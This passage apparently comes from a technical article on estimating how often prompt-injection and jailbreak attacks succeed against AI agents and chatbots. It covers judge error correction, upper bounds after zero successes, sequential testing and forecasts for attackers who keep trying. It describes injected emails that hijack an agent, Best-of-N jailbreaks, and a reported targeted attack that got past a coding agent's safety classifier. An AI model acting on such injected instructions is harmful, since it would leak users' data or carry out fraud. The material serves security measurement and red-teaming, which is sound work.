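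The number of valid responses is also missing. If each request was one attempt, the number of Fable 5.1's 8,000 coding attempts that got no valid response depends on what the 9.26% measures. It is about 50 if the 9.26% is a share of all attempts, and roughly 900 if it is a share of valid responses only. Publishing the four counts that Li and colleagues give would have shown which is correct.

### Errors by the judge

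Once a run counts as valid, something has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Two numbers describe how reliable that decision is. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly scores as failures. If the true ASR is p, the test will on average report

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

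The second term is the contribution from false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 0.2% and the judge catches every success but also marks 1% of failed attacks as successes. The observed rate is then 0.2% + 99.8% × 1%, or about 1.2%, which is six times the true rate. Five of every six reported successes are false.

False alarms distort the any-success rate more, because one is enough to mark a scenario as broken. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a scenario in which the attack never works has a 10% chance of being marked as broken after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200. An attacker with many tries may therefore appear strong only because the judge had many chances to make a mistake.

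Solving the equation for p gives a correction, often called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It works well when successes are common. Near zero, it subtracts two small numbers of similar size, so the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. For the email agent's observed 1.5%, with a sensitivity of 95%, the correction gives:

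| False-alarm rate | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 1.5% | 0% |
| 2% | −0.5% |

Testers rarely know the false-alarm rate precisely enough to choose between these rows. If people check 500 failed attacks and find that the judge raised five false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, which covers most of the table. The standard error of the corrected rate combines all three sources of uncertainty:

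SE(p)² ≈ [SE(observed)² + (1 − p)² × SE(specificity)² + p² × SE(sensitivity)²] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Adding runs shrinks only the first term. When p is close to zero, the sensitivity term almost vanishes, but the specificity term stays near its full size. With 500 checked failures, the specificity term alone contributes a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, more than twice a true rate of 0.2%. Reducing the standard error of a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 checked failures.

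When successes are rare, it is usually better to read every run that the judge flags. At an observed rate of 1.2%, 8,000 runs produce 96 flagged runs, which a person can check in a few days. Reading them all removes the false alarms without an estimate of the judge's specificity. Testers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to look for successes that the judge missed.

### How reliable model judges are

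*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. A classifier trained for the purpose had a recall (sensitivity) of 97.4% and a precision, the share of flagged responses that were successes, of 83.5%, so it would have overstated the ASR on this set by about 17%. Three general language models prompted as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. With the lowest-recall judge, the measured ASR would have been at most 7% of the true ASR.

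Gao recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall, and correcting the measured ASR by multiplying it by the precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. The precision also has to be measured at a similar success rate, because it falls when successes are rarer. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a precision of 99% if half the attacks succeed, but only 16% if 0.2% do.

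*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, based on more than 6,000 human labels of responses from four attacked chatbots. Four specialized automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses. The set was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that judges are bad at telling real successes from false alarms, but it doesn't mean that they misjudge half of all runs.

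The same study found that false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that slightly scrambles the request and tries up to 10,000 times, had the highest ASR before correction for precision and the lowest after it. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting several flagged responses before declaring a success helped more.

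Both studies dealt with chatbots, where the judge has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. Attacks on agents often have a more concrete goal, such as sending a login code to the attacker's address, which a program can check in the mail server's records. This check also doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work, which can mislead a model judge.

Jin and colleagues compared the two methods. They wrote a separate program for each of their 155 attacks to check the files and logs from a run for evidence of success. They also asked GPT-5.5 to judge the same runs without seeing the programs' verdicts. Across three agents, the two methods agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of cases, and their success totals differed by no more than three. For one agent, the programs found 69 successes and GPT-5.5 found 66. The methods disagreed on 11 cases, so the programs alone counted seven successes and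 GPT-5.5 alone counted four.

High agreement is less reassuring when successes are rare. For the agent with the lowest ASR, the methods disagreed on 9 cases, while the programs found only 24 successes. If two judges each flagged 1.5% of runs but never the same run, they would still agree 97% of the time. The disagreements also don't show which method was right. The programs require specific evidence, so they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. The model can recognize such variants but may misread them.

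A check of the final state can also miss a successful attack, because the agent might forward the code and then delete the sent message. The checker should read the record of tool calls as well as the mailbox. Checkers can have bugs too. When Sediqin and colleagues reran a benchmark's grading programs on saved output, some runs recorded as passes scored zero.

Testers can find many of these faults by giving the checker cases with known answers. For the email agent, they could forward the code by hand, once in the expected way and once through a calendar invitation, and confirm that the checker reports both. They could then run the agent on mailboxes with no hostile message, where every reported hijacking is a false alarm. These clean runs are an easy way to estimate the false-alarm rate of a program, but they may underestimate the rate for a model judge, because they don't include the attacker's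 text, which could mislead the judge.

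## How many runs a claim of resistance needs

The email agent resisted all ten attempts in 38 of its 40 scenarios, but ten attempts per scenario are weak evidence of resistance. Suppose the company fixes the agent, writes 40 new scenarios and runs each ten times without a hijacking. The measured ASR is 0%, but the company still needs to know how high the true rate could be.

### The bound after no successes

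If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds in ten independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 26%. For 400 independent runs, it is 0.75%. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no successful attacks would occur less than 5% of the time.

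The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 30 runs, it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

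Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, so the result is compatible with a risk twelve times that of the old contrast agent. Similarly, if a developer's last model had an ASR of 0.15%, 167 runs of the new model without a successful attack would be compatible with an ASR twelve times as high.

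The 95% means that a tester who always fixes n in advance and calculates the bound this way will report a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, points out that the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. It also does not mean that no attack will succeed in the next runs.

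Testers also have to count n correctly. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack that makes several passes at a target as one trial with a fixed budget. By this rule, the adaptive search that Li and colleagues ran against their defence counts as 30 trials, one per target, however many attacks it tried on each. None succeeded, so the upper bound on the share of such targets that a search of that size would break is 9.5%.

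### When one or two attacks succeed

A claim of resistance can survive a few successes if the test is large enough. For x successes, the bound is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would occur 5% of the time:

Σ_{j=0}^{x} C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

Solving this for n gives the number of independent runs needed to bring the bound down to a chosen limit:

| Limit on the ASR | No success | One success | Two successes |
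|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The first successful attack raises the number of runs required by nearly 60%, and the second raises it by about another third. A stricter confidence level adds fewer runs than a stricter limit. A limit of 1% takes 459 clean runs at 99% confidence, compared with 299 at 95%.

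The smallest test is the hardest to pass for an agent whose true ASR is below the 1% limit. An agent with a true ASR of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 runs without a hijacking only 22% of the time, and even an agent with a true ASR of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The 0.1% agent passes 92% of the time if the testers plan 473 runs and allow one successful attack, and 97% of the time if they plan 628 runs and allow two. An agent at exactly 1% passes any of the three tests about 5% of the time, so the extra runs reduce the developer's risk of an unlucky failure without changing the customer's protection.

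### From many attempts to one

A limit of 1% sounds strict until the attacker can try again. To keep the chance of any success in k attempts at or below r, the rate per attempt must satisfy

p ≤ 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k)

For a 5% risk over 100 attempts, p can be at most 0.051%. Putting this limit into the formula for clean runs gives

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The number of runs is proportional to the number of attempts the agent has to withstand:

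| Attempts the agent must withstand | 20% risk | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 135 | 585 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 1,343 | 5,841 | 29,808 |

If n runs are all clean, the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/n), at 95% confidence. After 400 clean runs, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be as high as 53%. When k equals n, the bound is 95%, so a clean test gives almost no assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did.

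The 5,841 runs have to be independent, which in practice means running 5,841 scenarios once each. At the earlier prices of $20 per scenario and $1 per run, that would cost about $123,000. A much cheaper design covers an attacker who keeps trying in one scenario. The testers draw 59 scenarios at random and make 100 attempts in each, which takes 5,900 runs and costs about $7,100. If no attempt succeeds, the any-success rate at 100 is at most 5%, because each scenario counts as one observation and 59 observations without a success give a bound of 5%. This bound doesn't require scenarios to have equal odds of success or attempts within a scenario to be independent. The 5,841-scenario design also covers an attacker who picks a new scenario for every attempt.

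### Intervals near zero

The usual 95% interval, which Miller recommends for language model tests, runs from 0% to 0% when no attack succeeds, even if the standard error is adjusted for clusters. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) described the same problem in clinical studies, where researchers often omitted the interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against Miller's approach for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

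The failure is much worse at the rates typical of a security test. If the true ASR is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 runs have no success, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. A few thousand runs can still be too few. If the true ASR is 0.05%, 22% of tests with 3,000 runs have no success. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but when the ASR is near zero, the number of successes matters more than the number of runs.

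Three other intervals avoid the collapse. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, and the bounds calculated so far are its one-sided version. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of the measured rate p̂. Its endpoints are the solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p) / n

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With no successes, p̂ is zero and the upper end is z² / (n + z²). *AgentCIScope* (2026) uses this interval for the share of 936 agent tasks in which private information leaked. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. With a Beta(a, b) prior, x successes in n runs give the posterior distribution Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Setting a and b to 1 makes all values of p equally likely beforehand.

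For 400 independent runs, the two-sided 95% intervals are:

| Method | No success | One success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.24% to 0.74% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.92% | 0.01% to 1.38% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.95% | 0.04% to 1.40% |
| Beta with uniform prior | 0.01% to 0.92% | 0.06% to 1.38% |

The Clopper–Pearson figure of 0.92% is higher than the 0.75% above because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Reports should state whether their bounds are one-sided or two-sided. The lower bound matters less here. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output, so such a sample can't show that harm is possible either.

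Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. This is a weak reason for a claim of resistance, because the upper ends in the table are nearly the same and only Clopper–Pearson guarantees its error rate for every value of p. The difference can matter in a one-sided test, where the Wilson bound after no successes is about 2.7/n instead of 3/n. With the Wilson bound, a tester could claim an ASR below 1% after 268 runs with no successes, but an agent with an ASR of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time.

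### How much the prior decides

The uniform prior gives almost the same bound as Clopper–Pearson because, after a clean test, it has the effect of one additional clean run. But other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral give very different answers. These are the results for no success in 400 independent runs:

| Prior | Average of the posterior | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 0.25% | 0.74% |
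| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 0.12% | 0.48% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.02% | 0.15% |

All three priors are symmetric around 50%. The smaller the two parameters, the more of the prior's weight lies close to 0% and 100%. A clean test rules out the values near 100%, which leaves the weight near 0%. Winkler and colleagues show that making the parameters smaller can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. For the 167 patients, it ranges from almost zero to 1.8%.

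They recommend an informative prior, based on what is known about the risk. For the new contrast agent, they choose one with an average of 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both values. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

Most of this gain comes from the shape of the prior. Before any patient receives the new agent, Beta(0.042, 27.96) already assigns a probability of about 66% to a risk below one in a million. Few people who knew only that the old agent harmed 15 patients in 10,000 would believe that. Such a prior is even harder to defend in a security test, because the developer benefits from a low figure and attackers look for cases that past experience predicts poorly. Anyone making a Bayesian claim of resistance should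 therefore report the result under several priors, including the uniform one.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound isn't cautious in every calculation. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower and raised that chance to 5.3%. The same problem arises when testers correct an ASR for errors by the judge. If the judge raises no false alarms in 500 checked failures, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.6%. Using that bound would lower the email agent's original ASR from 1.5% to 0.9%, so the cautious choice here is to assume no false alarms.

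### No success in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a prominent claim of resistance. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the tool calls of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and blocks dangerous ones so the user doesn't have to approve each action. Other checks scan the results of tool calls for hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the product on 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten runs of each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

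The other results suggest that 720 is the number of attempts per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 5.83% in a comparable mode of Codex and 19.03% with full access, which correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. The three Claude models averaged 0.09% without auto mode, which fits 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

The 720 attempts on one model come from only 72 scenarios, so they may not be independent. If they were, the upper bound on the model's ASR would be 0.42%. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the share of such scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The average ASR can't be higher than that share, so 4.1% is also an upper bound on the ASR, however strongly the attempts within a scenario are correlated. Both bounds treat the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that the claim covers.

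Neither bound rules out scenarios that break only after many attempts. Suppose a fifth of all scenarios are vulnerable, and each attack attempt on them has a 2% chance of success. If a random sample of 72 scenarios were run ten times each, there would be a 6.8% chance that no attack succeeded, so a clean result could not rule out this level of vulnerability at 95% confidence. An attacker with 200 attempts per scenario would break 98% of the vulnerable ones.

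Pooling the three models' 2,160 attempts in auto mode would lower the bound to 0.14% if the attempts were independent, but the models faced the same 72 scenarios and probably share many strengths and weaknesses. The results also can't show how much auto mode contributed, because even at the 0.09% rate measured without it, 2,160 independent attempts would have a 13.5% chance of all failing.

### Borrowing the clustering

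The correct upper bound on the ASR lies between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how strongly successes cluster in scenarios. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate that clustering. Every scenario has a measured rate of zero, so the estimated variance is zero both between and within scenarios, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is zero divided by zero. As noted earlier, resampling whole scenarios doesn't help either.

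Testers therefore have to assume an ICC or take one from a test with some successes. The table shows two ways to apply the ICC to the Trajectory Labs results. One divides the 720 runs by the design effect and applies the exact bound to the resulting number of runs. The other, a beta-binomial model, assumes that the scenarios' success probabilities follow a beta distribution and finds the average probability at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing no successes.

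| ICC | Where it comes from | Bound with the design effect | Bound with the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent runs | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.07 | Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| 0.37 | The email agent's first test | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.74 | Zhou and colleagues' programming problems | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | All runs of a scenario have the same outcome | 4.1% | 4.1% |

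The two methods differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability that no attack succeeds in the whole test. The ICC alone doesn't determine that probability, which also depends on the assumed distribution of risk between scenarios.

Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian version that needs no fixed ICC because it places a prior on both the strength of the clustering and the average rate. In their simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Their prior gives a 63% probability that the ICC is above 0.5. For 72 clean scenarios of ten runs, the method gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.4%. It is a reasonable default, but after a clean test the assumption about clustering still comes from the prior.

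The best estimate of the ICC would come from the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol was hijacked about 42 times in auto-review mode on the same 72 scenarios, and the number of hijackings in each scenario would show how strongly successful attacks cluster, at least for that model. Anthropic's article doesn't give those counts.

The choice of attacks also limits the claim. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the test measured resistance to attacks not tailored to the new models or to auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. Later that month, wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported a targeted attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

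### Deciding when to stop

All the bounds so far require the testers to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they check the bound after every run and stop as soon as it falls below 1%. They stop at 299 runs if there have been no hijackings, at 473 if there has been one, and at 628 if there have been two. Each of these numbers is correct for a test whose length is fixed in advance, but checking repeatedly gives a bad agent several chances to pass. An agent with an ASR of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 runs, a 7.6% chance of passing by 473 and a 9.3% chance by 628. With no limit on the number of runs, it would eventually pass.

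If a test plans 299 runs and allows no successful attacks, the agent fails at the first hijacking, so testers can skip the remaining runs without changing the result. As noted earlier, though, a test stopped this way overestimates the ASR.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks from the start. The standard one, the sequential probability ratio test, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The testers choose an acceptable rate p0 and an unacceptable rate p1. After every run, they calculate how much more probable the results so far would be under p1 than under p0:

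LR = (p1 / p0)^x × ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^(n − x)

With a 5% risk of each kind of error, they accept the higher rate once LR reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the lower rate once it falls to 1/19. Between those limits, they keep testing. The rule works because every sequence of results that ends at the lower limit is at least 19 times as probable under p0 as under p1. Summed over all such sequences, this gives an agent with the unacceptable rate only about a 5% chance of ending there.

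Let p0 be 0.1% and p1 be 1%. Each clean run multiplies LR by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each hijacking multiplies it by 10. If there are no hijackings, the test ends after 326 runs and accepts the lower rate. A single hijacking before then extends the test to 581 runs. If two hijackings occur within the first 185 runs, the test ends and accepts the higher rate.

On average, the sequential test takes about 400 runs if the true ASR is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%. A fixed-size test would need more than 473 runs to keep both error rates at 5%, and the plan with 628 runs and two allowed successes would be enough. But if no attack succeeds, the sequential test takes 326 runs, while the smallest fixed-size test takes 299.

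Accepting the lower rate doesn't establish an ASR of 0.1%, because the test only compares 0.1% with 1%. A fixed test of 326 clean runs has an upper bound of 0.91%, about nine times 0.1%. If the true rate is about 0.4%, the sequential test is about equally likely to accept either rate. The runs must also be independent, so testers who repeat scenarios should run each one a fixed number of times and apply the sequential rule to whole scenarios.

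A confidence sequence provides an interval after every run and doesn't require the testers to choose two rates. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate, so the testers can look whenever they like and stop for any reason. One construction compares the probability of the results averaged over all possible rates with their probability under a particular p. If p is the true rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Starting from 1, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval keeps every p for which the ratio is still below 20. After n clean runs, the upper end is

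1 − [1 / (20 × (n + 1))]^(1/n)

For 400 clean runs, this is 2.2%, about three times the fixed-sample bound of 0.75%, and getting below 1% takes 984 clean runs instead of 299. Testers who expect a rate close to zero can get a narrower interval after a clean test by giving more weight to low rates, instead of weighting all rates between 0 and 1 equally. They have to choose the weights before the first run.

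## Estimating the success of an attacker who keeps trying

The company ran each email scenario ten times, but a patient attacker can send hundreds of emails. The estimators for the any-success rate work only when the number of attempts is no larger than the number of runs per scenario. To estimate the rate for more attempts, testers have to make assumptions about how the odds of success vary between scenarios and what the attacker changes from one attempt to the next.

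### What counts as another attempt

Security reports use "k attempts" to mean three different things. In CAISI's test, it meant repeating the same attack 25 times, so only chance could change the outcome. It can also mean trying k different attacks from a collection. The third meaning is k rounds by an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds.

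Repeating one attack and trying different attacks can give very different results. Suppose a collection contains 20 attacks on one scenario, of which one always works and 19 never do. A randomly chosen attack succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 20 times still succeeds 5% of the time, while an attacker who tries all 20 is certain to succeed. Assuming that every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success gives 64%, which is wrong in both cases.

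Learning can also raise the odds. If the first attempt has a 1% chance and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next chance by a fifth, ten attempts succeed 23% of the time, compared with 9.6% at a constant 1%. The earlier rule that the any-success rate can't exceed the pooled calculation therefore doesn't apply to attackers who learn or who work through a list. Even then, the chance of at least one success can never exceed the sum of the chances of the individual attempts.

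### From ten attempts to a hundred

Assuming that every attempt has equal odds also overpredicts the attacker's success on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Its attacks come from a public arena where thousands of people try to break AI agents. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample from the arena. Anthropic used it in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The card doesn't specify whether each attempt used a different attack, but the design suggests that it did.

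The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. The card has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The article doesn't identify which chart its figures came from. The table compares the results with four models of how the odds vary between scenarios.

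| Attempts | Measured | Equal odds | Beta-binomial | Some scenarios immune | Some scenarios nearly immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 85% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 99% | 63% | 76% |

The beta distribution in the beta-binomial model has two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β), and the any-success rate is

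any-success rate at k = 1 − Π_{j=0}^{k−1} (β + j) / (α + β + j)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails after j failures in a row. The factors grow with j because scenarios where many attempts have failed tend to be the resistant ones. The results at 1 and 10 attempts give α = 1.15 and β = 23.4, and with these values the model predicts 85% at 100 attempts. This is closer than the prediction from equal odds, but 22 points too high. No beta distribution fits all three results, because the first two determine both parameters.

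A cruder model, which splits the scenarios into two groups, does better. If the attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time in the rest, the predictions are within half a percentage point of all three results. But the fit is just as good if the resistant group is 39% of scenarios and attacks succeed there 0.05% of the time, with 7.7% in the others. At 1,000 attempts, the first version still predicts a success rate of 63%, while the second predicts 76%. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish the two versions, because an attack that works once in 2,000 tries has only a 5% chance of succeeding within the first hundred.

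### Why the curve can follow a power law

Researchers first studied these curves in detail on chat models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the text-scrambling attack mentioned earlier, tested it on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. For most models, the negative logarithm of the any-success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts:

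−log(any-success rate at k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When the attack success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that no attempt has broken. The power-law decline was puzzling because, for any single request, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slower fall by the number of requests with success rates near zero. Let f(p) be the distribution of success probabilities across requests. The unbroken share after k attempts is

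U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only requests with a very small p are still unbroken, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero. Substituting u = pk gives

U(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C × k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function evaluated at b, is a constant here. For each request, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k. But at any k, some requests have a success rate of around 1/k or lower, and these keep the average from falling quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law, the distribution of success rates must have this shape near zero.

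The exponent b determines how much extra attempts help. At b = 0.25, each doubling of the attempts reduces the unbroken share by 16%, and halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. A power law through the ART results at 10 and 100 attempts has roughly this exponent and predicts a 79% success rate at 1,000. But it gives a negative success rate at one attempt, because the approximation holds only for large k.

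A power law also can't continue indefinitely in a fixed set of scenarios. Once the attacker has tried often enough to break even the hardest one, the unbroken share falls exponentially. This explains why Llama 3 8B is an exception in the Best-of-N data. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, and the curve fell faster than any power law. If some scenarios are immune, the curve levels off instead. The beta distribution can't represent this, because it gives every scenario some chance of success.

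### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this theory into a forecasting method called SABER. They make n attempts on each request, fit a beta distribution to the numbers of successes, and extend the measured any-success rate with a power law:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α

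The forecast uses only α from the fit and starts from the measured rate at n, which makes it less sensitive to departures from the beta distribution.

The tests of SABER used chat models and the same 159 HarmBench requests. Three kinds of attack, two target models and two automated judges gave 12 combinations. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6 points at most. The c/n shortcut described earlier was wrong by 12 points on average, because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. Such requests account for most of the later growth in the success rate.

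Which attack is stronger can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often in one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. They overtook it by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A tester who compared the two on single attempts would therefore have chosen the attack that works less well for a persistent attacker.

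These results support SABER only for attacks that usually succeed within 1,000 attempts, since the true rate at that point was at least 72% in every combination. The judge's false alarms inflate any-success rates in both the forecast and the result used to check it, so an accurate forecast doesn't validate the judge. The two judges disagreed by almost 10 points on one attack.

Few attacks on the email agent succeeded, so predictions for more attempts depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates. Fitting the beta-binomial model to the agent's 40 scenarios gives an α of about 0.023, and SABER's formula then predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break 11% of scenarios and 1,000 would break 14%. If the 38 scenarios without a hijacking are immune, 200 attempts break only the other two, or 5%. If each of the 38 has a success rate of 0.2%, 200 attempts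 break 36% of all scenarios. The test couldn't rule this out, because at that rate there was a 47% chance that all 380 runs of those scenarios would fail.

### Forecasting the most dangerous input

Averages over scenarios can hide the few inputs that almost always work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of inputs will be from a test of a few hundred. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

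ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method takes the ten highest scores and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line and extends it to shares too small to appear in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 10%. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −ln p, so the highest elicitation probability, p, rises to its square root. The forecast for the highest probability is then 32% among 10,000 queries and 56% among 100,000.

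In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude chat models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

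They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when an attacker tries many different queries once each. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries to up to 500,000 later ones were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. Testers can't do this for an agent, which may reach the attacker's goal through many sequences of actions. In a smaller experiment, the team instead sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the sampling took at least a million responses. The email test has only two scenarios with any success, and fitting the line requires ten scores.

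Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. They leave cases where either assumption fails to future work.

### Attackers who learn

Much of the published data on many attempts against agents comes from adaptive attackers. The table shows Shade's results against models without extra safeguards. The Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

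| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Scenarios broken in 200 attempts | Expected with equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
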